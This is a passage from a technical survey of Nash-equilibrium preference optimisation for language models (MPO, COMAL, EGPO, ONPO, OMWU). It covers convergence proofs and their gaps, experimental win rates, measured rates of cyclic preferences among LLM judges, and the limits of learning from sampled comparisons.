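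Munos and colleagues tried a neural-network version on text summarisation, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. They varied the reference's share in the opponent's mixture from zero (pure self-play) to one (always playing against the reference). A share of one eighth did best. The judge preferred its summaries to those of the self-play model 59% of the time, and to those of the model trained only against the reference 84% of the time. It also beat a model trained on a learned reward 60% of the time, although Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches rely on different learned models and that neither was carefully tuned.

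### Moving the reference

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a regularised equilibrium may not reflect what people actually prefer. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues make this objection precise by noting that a regularised equilibrium, unlike an equilibrium of the original game, can lose to another policy more than half the time.

Both papers propose the same remedy, which is to solve the regularised game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. The new policy π′ satisfies θ′ = θ + Pπ′/β, which is the implicit step from the earlier analysis of optimism, with step size 1/β. Solving the regularised game computes the future payoffs that OMWU only forecasts.

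For any equilibrium π* of the original game whose support lies within the reference's,

KL(π*‖π′) = KL(π*‖π) − KL(π′‖π) − π*ᵀPπ′/β.

The last term can only reduce the divergence, because an equilibrium never loses on average. The term is zero when the equilibrium has full support. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, the first round reduces the divergence from 0.087 to 0.042 and the second reduces it to 0.020. Near the equilibrium, each round divides the divergence by 1 + ω²/β², where ω = 0.1 is the speed of rotation. A smaller β therefore means fewer rounds, but each round takes longer to solve.

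**Magnetic preference optimization (MPO).** Wang and colleagues solve each round with a rule called magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference acts as the magnet:

θ′ = (θ + ηβθ_μ + ηPπ) / (1 + ηβ).

They show that this is the regularised multiplicative-weights update with a slightly smaller step size, η/(1 + ηβ). Each step divides the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at least 1 + ηβ if η ≤ β/L², where L bounds how fast payoffs change with the strategy. In a preference game L is at most 1/2, so for β = 0.1 the step size η can be 0.4, and the divergence then at least halves every 18 steps.

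For the original game, they prove that each reset strictly reduces the divergence from the nearest equilibrium, and conclude that the references converge to an equilibrium. They assume only that the first reference gives every response positive probability. (They also describe the original equilibrium as unique, which games with cloned responses show is not true in general.)

Without full support, the proof of that conclusion has a gap. It takes the smallest reduction over a closed set of references and treats it as positive, but the set can include references that give some response zero probability, where a reset may do nothing. In the earlier five-response game, suppose the reference is (0.293, 0.207, 0.293, 0.207, 0). The first four responses tie against it and the fifth would earn 0.017, but the penalty keeps the fifth at zero probability, so the regularised equilibrium is the reference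 itself. Orabona found the same kind of gap in an older convergence proof. An argument like his may well close this one, since the probability of a profitable response grows at every reset if it starts above zero. The paper's rate for the duality gap, of order 1/√N after N resets, doesn't apply here, because it requires a smooth regulariser and entropy is not smooth at the boundary.

COMAL uses the same outer loop but does not specify how to solve each round. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that some equilibrium of the original game has the same support as the initial policy. If that policy gives every response positive probability, the equilibrium must have full support. They use this assumption to show that every probability stays above a fixed positive level, so any limit of the sequence of policies also gives every response positive probability. A full-support strategy that a reset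 leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium, because all its responses have the same expected payoff.

The COMAL paper calls its full-support assumption mild, and it is weaker than assuming directly that the policy's log-probabilities stay bounded, as some earlier work does. But it is still demanding, because Brandl's result implies that large random preference games almost never satisfy it. COMAL may well converge in games that violate the assumption, but the published theorem doesn't cover them.

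The theorem allows approximate solutions as long as the error in round t shrinks like 1/t⁴, but the constant is very small. In the three-response game with a uniform start, the first round must be accurate to about 8 × 10⁻³¹ in KL divergence. Because the inner solver converges linearly, the bound above gives roughly 7,000 steps for the first round, and the number of extra steps in later rounds grows only in proportion to log t.

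### Extragradient preference optimization

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, keep the reference fixed but speed up the regularised game. Their method, EGPO, is the extragradient method with the pull towards the reference added to both the trial step and the real one:

θ_trial = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_μ + ηPπ,
θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_μ + ηPπ_trial.

When we compare the real step with the equilibrium condition at the trial strategy, skew-symmetry cancels the payoff terms. The remaining error comes from the difference between the trial and real strategies. For η ≤ 1/(1 + β), this error is small enough that each step multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ.

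The step size no longer has to shrink with β. For β = 0.1, the divergence halves about every seven steps, though each step needs two payoff vectors. One can bring the original game's duality gap below g by setting β in proportion to g. EGPO then needs on the order of 1/g steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/g² for regularised multiplicative weights. Both counts hold whatever the original game's equilibria are.

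EGPO also avoids nested optimisation. Nobody can set a neural network's log-weights directly, so other methods make each update by training the network until it minimises a loss. Zhou, Fazel and Du show that a single gradient step on a suitable loss produces the update when the policy is stored as a table.

| Method | Target | Guarantee for the last iterate | Full support needed in the original game? |
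|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | regularised equilibrium | KL of order 1/(β²T) | no |
| MPO, fixed reference | regularised equilibrium | linear | no |
| MPO, moving reference | original equilibrium | convergence | not assumed, but the proof has a gap without it |
| COMAL | original equilibrium | convergence | yes |
| EGPO | regularised equilibrium, or a small gap in the original game | linear, or a number of steps polynomial in 1/gap | no |

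### COMAL's experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested COMAL on three responses that beat one another in a cycle. Response b beats a and c beats b, each with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The unique equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Every method started at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

Plain multiplicative weights moved outwards from the equilibrium, as did iterative IPO and SPPO, two language-model methods that imitate it. Iterative DPO, which assumes a reward model, jumped between policies that each gave one response almost every time. INPO, which runs regularised multiplicative weights with a fixed reference, converged to a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. With the experiment's β of 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), which has a duality gap of 0.06 in the original game.

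COMAL reduced the gap to roughly 10⁻¹¹ over 5,000 steps, with a reset every 25 steps. Twenty-five steps are far too few to reach the accuracy the theorem requires, and the step size of 0.3 exceeds the inner solver's proven limit of 0.196, so the method can work outside the conditions its proof assumes. But the game has a full-support equilibrium, so the experiment does not show whether the method works in games that lack one.

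For language models, Liu and colleagues used INPO as the inner solver and reset the reference after each full pass through the training instructions. A mixture of two reward models both supplied the preferences and judged the results. In an earlier version of *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) had trained a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, and used a different judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that COMAL won.

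| Opponent | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4 | 90.7 | 74.5 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| IPO | 78.4 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| INPO | 64.2 | 57.9 | 51.3 |

The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the reference. After the first six training iterations, Liu and colleagues moved the reference and also made the penalty for departing from the latest policy fifty times stronger. INPO deteriorated after six iterations with the weak penalty, and it lost to COMAL 86% of the time with the strong penalty throughout. No baseline switched from the weak penalty to the strong one without moving the reference. The penalty stayed constant for Qwen2.5, so the 57.9% there is better evidence for the effect of moving the reference.

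A win rate above 50% against a few trained models is also much weaker than the equilibrium property, which must hold against every possible policy. On Llama, plain IPO beat the starting model more often than COMAL did (93.0% versus 90.4%) but lost heavily to COMAL head-to-head.

Wang and colleagues also report gains from moving the reference. In a safety task with Gemma-2B, three rounds of MPO lowered the average harm score from 6.4 to −11.4 on one set of prompts, where lower is safer. A version with a fixed reference did clearly worse. These results don't show how the methods compare with OMWU on language models.

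### Reasons to stay near the reference

If a developer trusts the preference matrix completely, the bias only does harm. Munos and colleagues give two reasons not to trust it completely. First, a learned preference model is more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, which often come from the reference policy. Second, the developer may already know that the reference policy is safe. A policy that drifts far from the reference can exploit the preference model's errors on responses where nobody has checked it.

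Moving the reference removes that anchor, but the damage so far looks modest. After COMAL training, Llama's score fell from 66.4 to 63.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, and rose slightly on mathematics problems, from 77.0 to 77.5. Scores can also fall with a fixed reference. DPO and IPO both penalise departures from the starting model, yet their reasoning scores fell to 51.0 and 53.4. Liu and colleagues recommend moving the reference occasionally, because a weak reference limits how good the policy can get. They advise against moving it at every step, which made training unstable.

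Regularisation also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to errors in P. Repeating the uniqueness argument with two preference matrices shows that if no entry changes by more than e, the equilibrium probabilities change by at most e/β in total. The original game has no such bound. In the four-response game from Knebel and colleagues, raising one preference probability from 0.69 to 0.71 moves 41% of the equilibrium's probability to different responses. With β = 0.1, the same change can move at most 10%.

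## Does the guarantee carry over to training language models?

The guarantee carries over only in part. The linear rate requires that the learner see exact payoffs and be able to set every probability separately. A developer training a language model sees only individual judgements between sampled answers, and each update to the network changes many probabilities at once. Researchers have confirmed the linear rate in simulated games, but it can't hold when preferences are estimated from samples, because the equilibrium depends on the exact preference margins and *t* comparisons determine a margin only to within about 1/√t.

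### Tests on simulated games

Chen and colleagues tested OMWU on the random preference matrices described earlier, representing the policy as a table in games with 10 responses and as a small neural network in games with 100. They built each matrix to act only in directions perpendicular to m random policies, so the game has a full-support equilibrium whenever m is at least 1.

The experiments compared OMWU with plain multiplicative weights, a regularised version of it, and four methods designed for language models: EGPO, MPO, SPPO and Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). The regularised methods used a penalty weight of β = 0.001.

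With a tabular policy, OMWU's duality gap fell linearly on every matrix, and the plots show it reaching 10⁻⁶. The regularised methods levelled off at a gap that depended on β. With a neural network, OMWU still did better than the other methods, but Chen and colleagues claim a consistently linear rate only for the tabular policy.

The bias that OMWU avoids here is small. The earlier bound of 2β log n implies that the regularised equilibrium has a gap of at most 0.005 with 10 responses and 0.009 with 100, so no opponent could beat it more than about 50.5% of the time.

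The step sizes were also larger than the theorem allows. The learning rate for the table, selected by grid search, was 9, which is η = 3.6 under Chen and colleagues' conversion formula. With margins of up to 1/2, ηL is 1.8, but the theorem requires it to be below 1/2. OMWU can evidently converge outside the proven range, but these runs provide little evidence about how fast it converges within that range.

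SPPO, MPO and ONPO all failed to converge. Each update in these methods requires inner training, which Chen and colleagues limited to 10 gradient steps. They suggest that 10 may be too few, but the methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others. ONPO's exact update is the same as OMWU's, so its failure must come from the inner training, not the learning rule.

The experiments don't test whether full support is necessary. Chen and colleagues don't separately analyze the games with m = 0, which lack a full-support equilibrium, and Wei and colleagues' theorem for unique equilibria almost surely covers those games. No experiment targets games that have several equilibria but none with full support, for which no convergence rate for OMWU is known yet.

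Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model, for lack of computing resources. Their network had only one prompt to learn, whereas a language model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, each with its own preference game. Their training loss also compares pairs of responses sampled uniformly. That is easy with 100 responses, but if the pairs were sampled this way from all possible texts, almost every pair would be gibberish.

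### Is the condition plausible for real responses?

If the game is played over all possible texts, no equilibrium has full support. A random string of characters loses to any sensible answer, so it lies outside the Smith set and has zero probability in every equilibrium.

A short list of good candidates is more promising. With three candidates and no ties, a full-support equilibrium exists exactly when the majority preferences form a cycle, so the share of three-candidate games that satisfy the condition equals the share of answer triples that form a cycle. In the other triples, one answer beats both others, and plain multiplicative weights already converges to it.

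Most of the recent measurements concern language models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare the answers that four triples of models gave to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied requests. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with three queries per pair. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions.

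| Study | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
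| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

Some of these cycles are probably noise. Flipping a fair coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that. Xu and colleagues suspect that it often can't tell which answer is better and falls back on biases, such as those caused by the order of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest when all three models were about equally good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports, from earlier studies, that weaker judges are less consistent.

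The cycles largely disappear when preferences are averaged over many instructions. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences this way, over all their instructions, and found no majority cycle among 20 models. Barring ties, one of those models would then be a Condorcet winner, meaning it is preferred to each of the others, so a game in which each player picks one of the models would have no full-support equilibrium.

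Longer lists are much more likely to contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. At most 30% of a document's triples were cyclic. But none of these eight-summary games can have a full-support equilibrium if we take the vote shares as the preference matrix. Each pair received three votes, and by the earlier parity argument, an odd number of votes per pair rules out full support when the number of responses is even.

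There is much less evidence about people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which human choices were transitive once the analysis allowed for randomness. Cycles can still appear in a population even if each person ranks the options consistently, because different people have different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for language models, whose answers may switch between several coherent orderings. Cycles of this kind are in P itself, so collecting more votes would not remove them.

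In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, and found a cyclic component that exceeds sampling noise and that no reward model can represent. This is a weaker condition than a majority cycle and can hold without one. In one of Xing's theoretical examples, A beats B and C by the same small margin, and B beats C by a larger one. With majorities of 52.5%, 52.5% and 62.2%, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back sum to 0.5, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires zero. A fitted reward model would rank B above A, but A is a Condorcet winner, so the game has no full-support equilibrium.

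Indirect evidence also suggests that the cyclic part of preferences is modest. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a cyclic term to an ordinary reward model. With the small model Gemma-2B-it, this improved the score on RewardBench 2, a test of preference prediction, by 1.23%.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often human majorities cycle among answers to the same prompt. The nearest figure is 6%, which Liu and colleagues found in simulated populations. If human majorities cycle about that often, or about as often as the better model judges do, full-support equilibria are the exception even with three candidate answers.

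### Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, applied the optimistic rule to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They call the method Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization, and they prove two results about it:

- The average of the policies over T steps has a duality gap of order 1/T.
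- The last policy converges linearly in KL divergence if the equilibrium is unique and η is at most 1/8.

The second result follows from Wei and colleagues' theorem for OMWU, so it doesn't require full support. The theorem does assume that the equilibrium is unique, which can fail when some answers are exact duplicates.

In practice, each iteration samples eight answers per prompt from the current policy. A separate preference model compares them in a tournament, and the algorithm keeps the best and the worst as a pair. It then trains the network twice on these pairs, first to get the running-total policy and then to get the policy that generates the next answers. The loss needs only the winner of each pair, so the algorithm doesn't have to estimate each answer's win rate.

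Zhang and colleagues compared ONPO with three other methods that also collect new answers during training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO | ONPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
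| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3-8B | 28.3 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B | 22.2 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 29.7 |
| Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B | 31.9 | 32.9 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 7.35 | 7.51 | 7.46 | 7.68 |
| MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B | 8.34 | 8.23 | 8.28 | 8.40 |

ONPO came first in five of the six comparisons. The Mistral model's average on six academic benchmarks rose from 54.6 to 55.4, so the training did not damage its general abilities.

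These are good results for the method but weak evidence for the theorem because, as with COMAL, win rates against a few opponents don't measure the duality gap.

The training also differed greatly from the setting of the proof. Zhang and colleagues varied η between 67 and 200, more than 500 times the theorem's limit. (The effective steps may have been much smaller, since training a network rarely minimises its loss completely.)

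They also describe three iterations as typical in practice. With T = 3, the algorithm updates the policy only twice. The first update has no earlier payoffs to compare with, so it takes a double step, and only the second update includes the optimistic correction. We can predict almost nothing about such a short run from a linear rate with an unspecified constant. Part of ONPO's advantage over INPO could come from the larger first step, or from training twice on each batch.

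### Learning from sampled comparisons

In the convergence theorems for OMWU, the learner receives the whole payoff vector Pπ at every step. Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so estimating the win rate to within 0.01 takes more than 10,000. In the running three-response game, no payoff against the uniform strategy is larger than 0.067, so an error of 0.1 could easily hide which responses are winning.

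Noisy judgements are a bigger problem near a full-support equilibrium, because every action's expected payoff approaches zero while the noise stays the same. Stochastic multiplicative weights drifts away from the equilibrium even when it starts exactly there.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, derived a limit on all learning rules from this loss of information. In their setting each player sees only the noisy outcome of her own action, and not what her opponent did. The row player loses one point with these probabilities, where h is a small unknown number that may be positive or negative:

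| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − h | 1/3 + h |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player should mix evenly whatever h is. The row player should choose row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6h), so she needs to learn h. But when the column player mixes evenly, both rows lose half the time, so the outcomes contain no information about h. If his probabilities are off by d, h changes the row player's chance of losing with row 1 by only 2dh.

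The row player can tell h from −h only if the sum of (dh)² over all steps reaches some fixed size. If the duality gap must shrink like t^(−a), then d can't exceed roughly t^(−a), and by step T the row player has to detect an h of about T^(−a). The sum is then of order T^(1−4a), which is large enough only if a is at most 1/4.

If only the *expected* gap has to be small, the column player can occasionally deviate by a large amount, and the limit improves to T^(−1/3). The average iterate can still achieve T^(−1/2). Fiegel and colleagues give algorithms that reach the last-iterate limits up to logarithmic factors.

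The difficulty comes from the tie that full support creates. It does not depend on small equilibrium probabilities, since all the probabilities in the example are close to 1/2.

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain the T^(−1/4) rate with high probability when players observe the payoff of their mixed strategies instead of a single sampled outcome (*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*).

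Preference learning is easier in one respect, because the developer chooses both responses and knows which two were compared. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this information raises the last-iterate rate to t^(−1/2) with high probability. The result holds for every zero-sum game with bounded payoffs, without assumptions about the equilibria.

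Their algorithm, which is not OMWU, estimates the payoff matrix and solves the estimated game with a penalty that keeps every probability positive. It then plays that solution for a while before updating again, making only about log t updates in t rounds. The method suits a short list of candidates, but not the set of all texts.

| What the learner sees | Last-iterate guarantee for the duality gap | Data needed to halve the guaranteed gap |
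|---|---|---|
| Exact payoffs, full-support equilibrium (OMWU) | linear, after a burn-in | a fixed number of extra steps |
| Sampled outcomes and both actions | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Sampled outcomes of own actions, gap in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| Sampled outcomes of own actions, gap with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |

Even when the developer can see both responses, she has to keep testing some bad ones. Hait and colleagues give an example that translates into a preference game. People always prefer response 1 to response 2, split evenly between 1 and 3, and prefer 2 to 3 by a small unknown margin. The developer can learn how exploitable response 3 is only by comparing it with response 2, so an algorithm that discarded response 2 early because it always loses to response 1 could not measure this.

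### Rare responses

Small equilibrium probabilities make estimation even harder. Suppose everyone prefers response 2 to response 3 and response 3 to response 1, but people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.51. Response 3 then has an equilibrium probability of about 1%. In a sample of 100 people, a majority would prefer response 2 to response 1 about 38% of the time. Response 2 would then be a Condorcet winner in the estimated game, which would have no full-support equilibrium. With 10,000 people, the chance of this error is about 2%.

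In that game, the contest that needs a precise estimate is between two common responses. Suppose instead that responses 2 and 3 each have an equilibrium probability of 1% and response 1 has 98%. This happens when the contest between 2 and 3 is unanimous and the other two majorities are about 50.5%. Halving the margin between 2 and 3 would nearly double both of their probabilities. But if the developer draws both answers from the equilibrium policy, only one comparison in 5,000, on average, will be between responses 2 and 3.

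Fiegel and colleagues similarly note that the error in a payoff matrix estimated from observed actions shrinks at the usual t^(−1/2) rate only if players choose every action in a non-negligible share of rounds. Chen and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem by drawing training pairs uniformly, so every response appears equally often, however rarely the policy produces it. ONPO draws responses from the current policy, so it would seldom sample a response with a probability of 1%, and almost never one whose probability has fallen to one in a million.
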